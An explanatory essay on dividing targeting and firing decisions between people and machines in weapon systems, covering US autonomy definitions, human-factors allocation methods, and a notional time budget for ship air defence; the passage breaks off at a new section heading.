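# Dividing Decisions Between People and Machines in Weapon Systems

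## What is divided between people and machines in a weapon

A modern weapon system combines people and automatic equipment. For example, a radar detects an aircraft, a computer estimates its course, an officer judges whether it is hostile, and either the officer or the computer then gives the command to fire. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which of these tasks people do, which machines do, and which they share. The people and equipment form a human-machine team, and their joint performance matters most, because even an excellent radar provides poor air defence if its crew is confused.

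A small attack drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people to operate, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. A pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to strike. Any proposal to automate the drone therefore concerns one or more of these jobs.

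### The six functions of an engagement

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from the decision to fire to the effect. Military planners often set it within a longer chain of six functions: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the defence of a base against air attack, the work looks roughly like this:

- **Find:** a radar detects an object in the sky, or a lookout sees it.
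- **Fix:** software works out where the object is and what it probably is, or an operator does so from the screen.
- **Track:** software follows the object from one radar sweep to the next, and an operator steps in when it loses one or confuses two.
- **Target:** an operator, or a rule in the software, picks this object for attack and assigns a weapon to it.
- **Engage:** an operator presses the button, or the computer issues the firing command, and the weapon goes to the target.
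- **Assess:** a sensor or an observer checks whether the shot worked, and the crew or the software settles whether to fire again.

Most public argument concerns the fourth and fifth of these, target and engage, because force begins there. But the earlier functions shape the information available to the person who decides whether to fire. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compare two ways of sharing the work. In one, a person identifies a target from their own knowledge of the situation and a machine follows it. In the other, a machine finds the target and hands it to a person to follow. They think the first is much less fraught. This makes sense because in the second, the person is busy and apparently in charge, but the belief that the thing is a target came from the machine.

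### Tracks and IFF

The operator of an air-defence system usually sees a track on a screen rather than the aircraft itself. A track is the system's running record of one detected object, including its position, speed and presumed identity. Software matches each new radar echo to an existing track and updates it, or opens a new track if none matches. When two aircraft cross paths, the software may swap their tracks, so that a "hostile" label passes to a friendly aircraft. If two radars report slightly different positions for the same aircraft, the software may create two tracks for it.

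An object's position and speed are measured, but its identity is inferred from such things as its course, height, point of origin and radio replies. On the screen, the identity can look as certain as the measurements.

One important source of that inference is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. A ground station or ship sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong code loaded, and an airliner cannot reply to the military's coded signal at all. People or software must therefore combine the lack of a reply with everything else they have to conclude that an aircraft is a foe.

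### Three classes of weapon

The definitions most people quote come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. It sorts weapons solely by who selects the target.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but it is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive defines these supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons rather than an intermediate category.

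A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of tank. A weapon designed to engage any tank of a selected model is therefore not semi-autonomous.

Semi-autonomous weapons even include "fire and forget" missiles whose seekers lock on only after launch. The crew relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the chosen targets are the only ones in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. The crew does choose the targets, but the missile need not be able to distinguish a chosen tank from another that drives into view. The weapon therefore counts as semi-autonomous partly because someone judged before launch that other targets were unlikely to be in view.

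### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until that person acts, and "on the loop" if the weapon will fire unless that person stops it. People are "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from the law-of-war centre at West Point, makes the point that many existing weapons fit several of the US definitions depending on the mode they are in. Its example is C-RAM, a defence against incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. Suppose, to simplify, that a gun of this sort has a switch with three positions:

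1. The software detects a mortar bomb, tracks it and recommends a shot, and the gun stays still until an operator presses the button. The operator is in the loop.
2. The gun fires by itself at any track that meets preset criteria, while an operator watches with a hand near the stop control. The operator is on the loop.
3. The gun fires by itself and the stop control is dead. Everyone is out of the loop.

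The radar, tracking software and barrel are the same in both switch positions, but the switch changes what happens when an operator freezes or looks away. In the first position, a bomb gets through, while in the second, the weapon fires at whatever the software has selected. Patriot missile batteries have a comparable choice between an automatic mode and one in which the crew fires.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, matches the loop terms to the directive's classes. The match is roughly right, but the Department defines operator-supervised weapons by their design, whereas the loop terms describe what people are doing at the time. If the operator in the second position walks away, the gun is still classed as an operator-supervised weapon, even though nobody is on the loop.

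US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen quoted an Army colonel, then in charge of requirements for counter-drone defence, who said that policy required a human to authorise each engagement. Allen replied that no such rule appeared in Directive 3000.09 or any other Pentagon policy. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, made the same correction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Yet in a June 2026 NOTUS news report, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official again attributed the human in the loop to the directive.

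The Department does require designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has defined "appropriate". As Tan recounts, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the conditions in which the weapon operates. That reason is defensible, but it means that someone still has to decide, for each weapon and setting, which judgements a person makes.

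### Striking what nobody meant to strike

The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An unintended engagement against one's own side or an ally is usually called fratricide.

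Such an engagement can result from what the Department calls a failure, in which a system loses some intended function, appears to lose it, or cannot perform as its makers intended. The causes it lists include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, equipment malfunctions, programming mistakes, degraded communications and battlefield situations that nobody anticipated. An enemy can also cause a failure by jamming a signal, spoofing it (sending a false one that imitates the real one), using decoys, attacking the software or infiltrating the supply chain. For the Department, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

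Under the one definition lie three cases, and they need different remedies.

A person or software may misidentify an object. If a friendly jet is labeled hostile, the crew treats it as an enemy. The mistake can occur long before anyone fires the weapon. Early in the war with Iran, NOTUS reports, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data, reportedly out of date, listed as a military facility. Better missile guidance would not have prevented that strike.

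A weapon can also select the right object in the wrong circumstances. An incoming rocket is a proper target for an interceptor, but Lundgren and Wood warn that the debris may come down on a town. An enemy launcher is a proper target only until a ceasefire takes effect. Limiting where and when the weapon may act helps in such cases, while better identification does not, because the object was identified correctly. The directive sets such a limit by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of commander and operator, or else to break off or get further input from the operator.

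Sometimes a weapon acts when nobody meant it to, because the crew left the gun in its automatic position after the raid ended, a software fault issued a firing command, or an intruder got into the controls. Since nobody was judging targets in these cases, the remedies are locks, cybersecurity and controls that make the current mode plain. The Department of Defense requires an interface that shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, with clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

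A real event can involve more than one of these cases. For example, a crew might forget the switch, and an hour later the gun might fire on a friendly helicopter whose transponder has failed. An investigator who records only "IFF failure" would account for the misidentification but miss that the gun should not have been live.

### Why one label misleads

With the switch in its first position, the gun tracks automatically and fires manually. It is correctly labeled "semi-autonomous", which means that an operator selects the target. The label doesn't specify whether a person or the machine finds the target, identifies it or chooses when to fire. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may automatically acquire, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target, provided that an operator keeps control over selection. The crews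 of two semi-autonomous weapons can therefore differ in nearly everything they do besides selecting targets.

The label "autonomous" also does not measure how advanced a weapon is. CSIS gave the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that is decades old. In its autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, homes in on the source and attacks. That makes it an autonomous weapon by the US definition, and building one takes only ordinary software. A hypersonic missile that used machine learning to improve its flight path would be far more sophisticated, but this would not make it autonomous, because the machine learning would not select targets.

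### The 2026 argument over definitions

These distinctions became a political matter in 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews. In a draft dated 3 November, Lundgren and Wood still quote the 2023 wording as the US definition.

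CSIS and Tan differ on how much an update should change, but less than their titles suggest. CSIS wants a wider definition. It argues that people take "autonomous weapon system" to mean the drone or the missile, while the choice of what to strike is moving into the software that merges sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. Its definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether that agent sits in a munition or runs as the software commanding one. Tan would keep the existing classes and clarify them, but also expects that the individual weapon may stop being the main place where autonomy lies, and wants the update to deal with AI that plans operations and proposes courses of action.

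The main disagreement is over whether the current wording already covers command software. CSIS concedes that the US test is based on function and that software could meet it. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and it leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary. NATO's glossary, which Lundgren and Wood quote, includes all related equipment and even personnel in the term. Under a definition that broad, the directive already covers targeting software, and a clarification would be enough. Under a narrow one, a program could choose every target in a campaign and remain outside the directive as long as something else carried the explosive. An explicit sentence about such software would be useful in either case, and it would not require new classes.

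In Tan's most useful example, which concerns the old words, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it may, much of the selection has passed from a person to a machine in mid-flight, without anyone changing a setting.

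International bodies have also had trouble defining these weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, wrote in March that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In November, Lundgren and Wood reported one from the UN's group of governmental experts. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. They think this definition is too broad because it would include a system built only to shoot down missiles, since the system's debris can kill.

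Lundgren and Wood object to the US definition on similar grounds. Read literally, it covers landmines (which the directive has to exclude by name), combat dogs, and a chatbot that picks out foreign citizens online and sends them propaganda. It also describes what a weapon "can" do, so on a strict reading it doesn't cover a weapon that malfunctions, which is when the rules matter most. Lundgren and Wood propose a base definition limited to machine-based weapons that would select and engage targets "if properly functioning". The user then specifies, among other things, the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, and whether the targets are people or objects.

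A profile of functions is clearly better than a single label for someone dividing the work in a weapon. The gun with the switch is "automatic in find, fix and track" in the first position and "automatic in find, fix, track, target and engage" in the second. The profile is less useful as a rule for regulators because it does not show where extra scrutiny should begin, and Lundgren and Wood accept that a broad definition suits the most basic norms. They also give no scale for the "level" of autonomy, so whoever fills it in has to supply one. A designer would also want to know who can stop each function and how many seconds that person has to do it, which their examples leave out.

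## How to list the functions and assign each one

Someone has to list a weapon system's functions before anyone can divide them between people and machines. Each entry should be a verb and an object, such as "identify the track", without saying who or what performs it. "The operator checks the IFF display" is already an allocation because it assigns the task to the operator.

Take a notional system that defends a warship against missiles and aircraft. Its work comes down to eight functions:

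1. Search the sky and the sea surface for objects.
2. Track each object from one radar sweep to the next.
3. Identify each track: what it is, and whose.
4. Rank the hostile tracks by how soon each could hit the ship.
5. Assign a weapon to each, such as a missile, a gun or a decoy.
6. Authorise the use of force against a particular track.
7. Fire the weapon and guide it.
8. Assess the result, and fire again or break off.

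### Automating whatever can be automated

The oldest approach, which engineers follow more from habit than as a method, is to automate every function the technology allows and leave the rest to people. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014), who ran a laboratory on people and automation at Duke University, described this as the predominant view in engineering. Cummings wrote that many control engineers see the human as "a mere disturbance in the system".

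Researchers call the result "leftover allocation". *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) explains why it goes wrong. Engineers automate what they can specify in advance, so the automation works in ordinary conditions but breaks down in unusual ones, when the crew most needs help. While the automation is working, the crew's main job is to watch it. People do this badly, and Cummings puts the limit of focused attention at 20 to 30 minutes.

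On the ship, ordinary software can search, track, rank, assign weapons, fire and guide. It can even identify, if somebody accepts a rule such as "no IFF reply, closing fast, outside the air lanes, therefore hostile". The crew must then approve shots (if policy requires it), untangle swapped tracks, restart a frozen console and notice the software's mistakes. These jobs have only one thing in common, which is that nobody managed to automate them. To notice a wrong label, an operator has to know what the sky looked like a few minutes earlier, but none of the operator's duties involved looking at it then.

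### Fitts's list

In 1951 a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing for the US National Research Council about air traffic control, took a more principled approach by asking what people do better and what machines do better. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reprints their list of eleven entries.

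According to this list, people are better at detecting very faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general conclusion) and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (which includes computation) and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

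A designer using the Fitts list matches each function to the entries that resemble it, then assigns it to the side, human or machine, that those entries favour. Tracking goes to the machine because it is fast and repetitive, and authorising goes to a person because it calls for judgement. Identification is harder to place because recognising an odd flight pattern looks like a human strength, but applying the same test to 30 tracks at once looks like a machine strength. The list doesn't weight its entries, so two competent designers could cite it in support of opposite answers.

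The list has also aged, since machine learning systems now routinely perceive patterns and reason inductively. The group expected something like this and cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do. They also warned against assuming that a person could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down, but designers who copied the list often omitted that warning. By 1962 Fitts was calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

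Nehemiah Jordan raised a deeper objection in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 1963. He accepted the facts in the list but objected to comparing people with machines at all. To compare them, a designer has to describe both in the same terms, such as speed, force and accuracy, and those are terms for machines. Once a designer has described a human task that exactly, an engineer can usually build a machine that does it better, so the person loses the comparison. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, so designers should ask how each supports the other. For example, a radar has a longer range than a lookout, but the lookout may remember that a medical flight leaves the coast at noon, which a comparison of eyesight with radar would miss.

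### Levels and stages

Fitts's list forces a choice between person and machine. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced it with a scale of levels of automation. In the ten-level form that Cummings sets out, the computer does the following:

1. It gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
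6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

For a weapon, the most important step on this scale is from level 5 to level 6, where the operator goes from being in the loop to being on the loop.

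Dickerson and colleagues found that researchers overwhelmingly recommend moderate automation, which they equate with levels 5 and 6. But they describe level 6 differently. In their version, the machine acts and informs the operator, who then has a set time to intervene. The difference may not matter much in a power plant, where an operator can often close a valve that the computer has opened, but an operator can't undo the launch of an interceptor. A weapon requirement that specifies only "level 6" therefore leaves unclear whether the veto comes before or after the launch.

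A single level of automation also cannot describe a whole ship, because its computer might track at level 10 and fire at level 5. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing the work into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. On the ship, searching and tracking are acquisition, identifying and ranking are analysis, assigning a weapon and authorising force are decisions, and firing and guiding are action. Assessment starts the cycle again.

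A designer could set the levels high for acquiring, analysing and acting, and keep the decision at level 5. This is close to the standard advice. In Dickerson and colleagues' account of the stage model, automation suits lower-level work such as perception and identification, while people should keep authority over decisions.

A function's level or stage of automation doesn't guarantee how people will behave. Feigh and Pritchett point out that operators who are too busy or too poorly informed to judge a system's suggestions may in effect take orders from it, even if its level of automation is low. Operators may also constantly override a system with a high level. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agree with him that models of levels and stages may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and so may predict it wrongly. The US National Academies'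 *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defends levels because they can change over time and because no designer of automation can avoid choosing them. Both points are true, but they support using levels to record a design rather than to predict how well it will work.

### What happens to the rest of the job

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so counting who does what cannot capture its effects. Designers who use any of these methods to move functions between people and machines may assume that everything else stays the same. Dekker and Woods call this assumption substitution, the idea that a machine can replace a person at one task as a new part replaces an old one. They would have designers ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

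An experiment on weapon release in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) shows the effect on a small scale. Twelve pilots, with experience ranging from just under 100 hours to 5,500, flew a single-seat flight simulator. Each pilot had to keep the aircraft on a marked path, reset any of five lights and four gauges that went out of range, and attack ground targets, all at the same time. Each target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and each shape required a different weapon.

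Only the targeting job varied. In the manual condition, the pilot found the target, recognised its shape, chose a weapon and fired. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and selected the weapon, and the pilot checked the results and fired. With full automation, the computer also fired the weapon. Each pilot flew three four-minute manual trials and, between them, one six-minute trial with each kind of automation. Hancock varied the order of the two automated trials. Targets appeared about once a minute. On the last target of each automated trial, the computer selected the wrong weapon by design. To keep the pilots watching during full automation, Hancock told them they would have to report how many targets the system had correctly destroyed.

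Pilots strayed furthest from the path in the manual condition, less with partial automation, and least with full automation. (The paper reports average errors of 1.19 for manual trials and 1.37 for automated ones, which contradicts its abstract, statistical tests and discussion. The two figures were probably swapped.) Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster with partial automation (3.28 seconds) than with full automation (3.81 seconds), and response times in the manual trials did not differ reliably from either. The pilots' own ratings of workload did not differ between conditions.

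According to Hancock, pilots under full automation kept their eyes on the middle of the display, where the targets were, because the computer might fire at any moment. When the computer needed their consent to fire, they were free to look at the gauges in the corner.

Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release, but the experiment gives only modest support for this. Pilots flew better when the computer did the firing, and flying was the job they ranked first. When they kept control of firing, they responded half a second faster to a row of lights. With twelve pilots, both differences between partial and full automation only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. Targeting was nearly perfect throughout and none of the targets were friendly, so the results cannot show whether requiring a pilot's consent prevents bad shots.

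The experiment is better evidence for Dekker and Woods. Hancock changed who performed the last step of the targeting job. Performance changed on two other jobs, but a designer who looked only at targeting would have seen no difference.

Even so, an engineer can hardly begin by asking how people and machines will work together, because somebody must propose an allocation before anyone can find out how it affects the crew. The software team has to know whether to write an identification module, and the shipyard has to know how many consoles to fit. Cummings, who spent more than a decade teaching engineers to consider the human early, knows the criticisms of lists and levels but still credits levels with giving designers a language for discussing competing designs. An allocation by substitution is useful as a first draft but does harm if nobody revises it.

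### Allocating by uncertainty

A better first draft would consider how hard each function is at the time it is performed. Cummings starts from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge, and adds expertise as a fourth kind.

Skill-based behaviour, such as holding an aircraft at a steady height by correcting small errors, is practised and nearly automatic. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and follows a stored procedure, as when an engine light comes on and the pilot turns to the manual. In knowledge-based behaviour, no procedure determines what to do, so the person has to reason from an understanding of how things work. Cummings's example is the captain who lost his engines over New York in 2009 and chose to land on the Hudson River rather than at a nearby airport. Expertise comes from using such knowledge under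 very different conditions. A pilot who has handled many system failures has more expertise than one who has flown the same number of hours without a failure.

The case for automation generally weakens from skill-based functions to those that require expertise, because uncertainty rises. Skill-based functions are the best candidates if reliable sensors can measure the state of the world and the size of the error. Rule-based functions are possible candidates if the rules are established and tested. For knowledge-based functions, Cummings proposes that the machine organise and filter the data while a person reasons about them. A person leads on functions that require expertise, with help from the machine.

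The uncertainty can come from outside, as with weather or an enemy's movements, or from inside, as with an iced-up sensor or a tired operator. A function can therefore change category even when the software stays the same. For example, following a radar track over open ocean is a skill, but following it through heavy jamming while two other tracks cross it may require considerable knowledge.

The table below assigns the ship's eight functions by two methods. One column uses the four stages, with the usual advice that machines acquire, analyse and act while people decide. The other uses Cummings's rule.

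| Function | By stage | By uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Acquire: machine | Skill, with a reliable radar: machine |
| Track | Acquire: machine | Skill: machine |
| Identify | **Analyse: machine** | **Knowledge, when evidence is thin: person, with the machine gathering evidence** |
| Rank | Analyse: machine | Rule, from measured position and speed: machine |
| Assign a weapon | Decide: machine suggests, person approves | Rule, with room for exceptions: machine suggests, person approves |
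| Authorise | Decide: person | Expertise: person |
| Fire and guide | Act: machine, once authorised | Skill: machine, once authorised |
| Assess | Acquire and analyse: machine reports; the choice to fire again is a person's | Rule, then expertise: machine reports; the choice to fire again is a person's |

### Why the methods disagree on identification

The two columns match on seven of the eight functions but differ on identification, because the two methods sort functions by different properties. The stage method sorts by position in the sequence. Identification comes before the decision, so it counts as analysis, along with ranking. Cummings's rule sorts by how far the evidence settles the answer. By that test, identification has little in common with ranking, because it requires an inference, while ranking is arithmetic on radar measurements.

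Suppose an aircraft takes off from a coastal airfield that both airliners and fighters use, turns towards the ship and does not answer the IFF signal. Under the stage allocation, the software combines these clues, labels the track hostile, ranks it first and suggests a missile. The officer who authorises fire sees the case only then, as a hostile aircraft closing on the ship with a weapon already assigned, and has little left to decide. Under the uncertainty allocation, the software shows the same clues without a label, and an operator has to judge what they mean. That operator may know that an airliner is late, or may try calling the aircraft on a civil radio frequency.

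For a weapon, the uncertainty rule works better than the stage method, because the stage method classifies identification as analysis and so obscures how much of the decision depends on identification.

Cummings's reason for preferring the person has weakened. It rested partly on the limits of computers in 2014, when the article described as a recent "breakthrough" a program that recognised cats in unlabelled images with 15.8 percent accuracy. Machine learning has improved greatly since then. When the evidence is thin, a person with the same information as the software has no obvious advantage over it. The better argument today is that people often have information the software lacks, such as the news about the late airliner, and can get more. That argument is weaker if the ship's designers give the software the flight schedules and radio calls, and they will then have to measure whether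 people or the software make fewer mistakes.

They could also notice that "identify" was a poor entry on the list because it covers two functions, classifying the object from its speed, height and radar echo, and declaring it hostile. Software can do the classifying under either method, and a person can do the declaring. But when an object is skimming the waves at the speed of a missile, its classification is almost enough to declare it hostile, because no airliner flies like that, and there may be no time to consult anyone. The commander might let the software declare such objects hostile by a rule set in advance, and leave the doubtful aircraft to a person.

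Another option is to reverse the usual arrangement and have software monitor the operator, since it can watch for mistakes without getting bored. Feigh and Pritchett recall a suggestion from Fitts that "machines should monitor men". On the ship, an operator would declare the track hostile, and the software would flag the declaration if the track's course matched an air route.

### Checking the allocation as a whole

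A table like the one above assigns each function separately, but the crew will have to perform all of theirs together during a raid. Feigh and Pritchett drew five requirements for an allocation from a review of the problems researchers had found in working systems. They do not look for the best allocation, and doubt that any single one would suit every kind of operation.

First, each person or machine must be capable of every function assigned to it. Most methods check this, but often not strictly enough for machines. Designers tend to ask only whether a machine can carry out a function in expected conditions, while they also expect a person to answer for the outcome. Since a machine can't be held accountable, someone on the crew remains responsible for its actions, perhaps without the means to judge them.

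Next, each person or machine must be able to handle all its assigned functions at once. If an operator needs 20 seconds to identify a doubtful track, three such tracks in ten minutes are manageable, but six in one minute require two minutes of work. Automation usually lowers the average workload, which tempts planners to cut the crew, but it can leave the peaks as high as before or make them higher. Feigh and Pritchett compare this to a fire station, which is staffed for emergencies rather than for the average day.

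The functions assigned to a person should also form a coherent job, drawing on the same information and serving a purpose the person can see. Authorising fire fits well with identifying doubtful aircraft, because both depend on knowing the air picture, but not with restarting frozen consoles.

The third requirement concerns teamwork. Every division of the work creates coordination functions that were not on the original list. If the software does the identification, someone has to check its labels. If the operator does it, someone has to enter the result, and the software needs instructions for what to do until then. The designer should add these functions to the original eight and assign them, or the crew will do them in whatever time is left.

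An allocation must also suit the way the work unfolds. Feigh and Pritchett describe an aircraft whose pilot controls pitch while an automatic throttle controls speed. Pitch and speed affect each other, so the throttle's corrections keep forcing the pilot to make new ones. Identification and ranking are also linked on the ship. If a person identifies tracks and the software ranks only hostile ones, the software must wait for the person to identify each track. If the software ranks unknown tracks as well, it may put an airliner at the top of the list, where it will look like a threat.

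Finally, the allocation should be decided deliberately and early. Once a company has built the consoles and software, changing whether a person or a machine does the identification may cost more than anyone will pay, leaving the navy to try to correct the division through procedures and training.

Engineers can check some of this by measurement. *Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) presents measures for eight issues, including workload and the stability of the work environment. Analysts can take these measurements from a computer model, a realistic simulation with people in it, or real operations. A model can show, well before the ship is built, that six doubtful tracks in a minute will overload one operator.

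### Comparing alternative teams

Designers can use the five requirements to identify a bad allocation, but they need other methods to produce a better one. Roth, Sushereba and Militello (2019) reviewed methods for designing teams of people and highly autonomous machines, such as drones, and found that most documented projects had used only one method. They recommend combining four activities.

Designers first analyse the demands of the operation. For the ship, they would study the air traffic near the coast, the likely size of a raid, and the information the crew gets from radio and briefings but the computer does not. They then consider several ways to divide the work. Software or an operator might identify everything, or the two might split the function as described above.

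The third activity is to examine how people and machines depend on each other in routine and unexpected conditions. With identification split between the operator and the software, the designers would ask what the operator does if the software stops classifying in the middle of a raid, or if a radar fault turns one aircraft into two tracks. The last activity is to compare what each alternative gains and gives up. Letting software identify everything might save a crew member and handle larger raids, but it might also mislabel more unusual aircraft. No method can determine how many wrong labels are acceptable to save a sailor's salary, but the comparison at least presents that choice to someone with the authority to make it.

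*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) adds that these trade-offs include trust, the design of people's jobs and how people divide work among themselves. The table's label "person" doesn't show that division. If one officer both identifies and authorises, nobody has to pass information along, but the identification isn't checked by a second person.

Ernst, Militello and Roth describe a six-step process in which modelling and simulation is a separate step. They applied it to an attack mission for a planned US Army reconnaissance helicopter, to examine both the crew and the allocation of functions. Weapon designers can therefore use the process on a real programme, but one case study does not show that it produces better allocations than a cheaper method would.

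### Simulation, changing allocations and language models

Designers can use simulation to compare allocations before anyone builds the system. Dickerson and colleagues wanted to know whether the US nuclear regulator's 1983 guidance needed updating, so they screened 8,729 items and kept 123. About 39 percent used purely qualitative methods, such as expert discussion and descriptive levels. About 24 percent used quantitative methods, often with a model or simulation of the working environment, and 27 percent mixed the two. The quantitative methods were not significantly newer, and the field still relies heavily on expert judgement after four decades of cheaper computing.

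Some newer simulators are deliberately simple. Rancor is a basic digital version of a nuclear control room that can run at different levels of automation. A companion model, HUNTER, quickly generates large amounts of simulated human performance data. Researchers can also recruit members of the public in place of scarce operators, so they can test many allocations.

This works because the simplified control rooms concentrate on skill-based and rule-based tasks, which novices and professionals perform in much the same way. That seriously limits the method's use for weapons. The ship's designers could learn a lot about weapon assignment from students at desktop consoles, but the function they most need to settle is identifying a doubtful aircraft. That task is knowledge-based, so they would need people who have stood watch at sea.

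The papers in the review also strongly favour allocations that change during operation over fixed ones. In one assembly experiment, the system gave a robot more tasks whenever the human worker slowed down or made too many errors, and returned them once the worker recovered. A similar trigger on the ship would hand identification to the software as the raid grew, when the sky is most confusing. Most of the papers recommend letting the person decide when to hand over, partly to avoid surprises. That is the safer choice for a weapon, although Feigh and Pritchett caution that any reallocation during operation makes the work less predictable.

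Dickerson and colleagues suggest using large language models to improve the existing methods, but only as future work. A designer might reasonably use one to draft the list of functions or look for missing ones. The review contains no evidence that a language model can choose between two allocations.

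## Working out whether a person has time to decide

Leaving doubtful aircraft to a person makes sense only if the person has time to identify them. The usual argument for more autonomy in weapons is that people are too slow. More precisely, designers must automate a function against a given threat if a person needs more time to perform it than the threat allows. Designers can estimate both times in seconds for a particular weapon and check whether the argument holds.

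### The time budget

The time budget is the seconds between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response still works. The equipment uses some of them, and a person gets the rest:

**time for judgement = time to the last useful intercept − tracking time − interceptor launch and flight time**

The last useful intercept happens well short of the ship. Ousborne's *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, warned that debris from a very close intercept could still damage the ship. Tracking time is the time the radar and software need to turn the first echoes into a track good enough to shoot at.

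Engineers often specify "reaction time", which Ousborne defines as the time from detection to missile launch. This includes both the time the software takes to track the target and the time the crew takes to make a judgement. A contractor can therefore meet a demand for faster reactions by taking the crew out of the decision, without anyone having decided that they should be removed.

### A sea-skimming missile

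A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. The radar horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. For a radar at 20 m and a missile at 5 m, that is about 27.6 km.

Suppose the last useful intercept is 5 km from the ship, and the equipment takes 18 seconds: 6 to establish the track, 2 to launch and 10 for the interceptor to reach that point. These values do not describe a real ship.

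| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to 5 km | 75 s | 25 s |
| Machine time | 18 s | 18 s |
| **Time for judgement** | **57 s** | **7 s** |

The faster missile flies three times as fast but leaves only an eighth of the time for judgement, because the time the machine needs stays the same. An operator who needs 15 seconds to decide has enough time if the missile flies no faster than about 690 m/s.

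If the missile is faster than about 1,260 m/s, a person has no time to decide, and the equipment is also too slow to stop it. The US Navy, quoted in the Isegoria blog post *They both fly low and move fast*, expects some low-flying hypersonic missiles to hit as little as 10 seconds after they cross the horizon. The notional ship could not stop such a missile even if no authorisation were needed. The ship would need earlier detection or faster interceptors.

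The result also depends heavily on the assumed 18 seconds. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) assumed that a hypothetical surface-to-air system would react in 8 seconds and that its interceptors would average Mach 5. Those figures would cut the machine time to about 11 seconds and leave 14 seconds for judgement against the faster missile, though an interceptor could hardly average Mach 5 over 5 km.

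A crew that wants time for a second shot must fire the first one sooner, which leaves less time to decide. If checking for a miss takes 3 seconds, the first intercept has to happen at least 15 seconds before the last useful one. This reduces the time for judgement against the slower missile from 57 seconds to about 33. A second shot at the faster missile is impossible.

### How long a judgement takes

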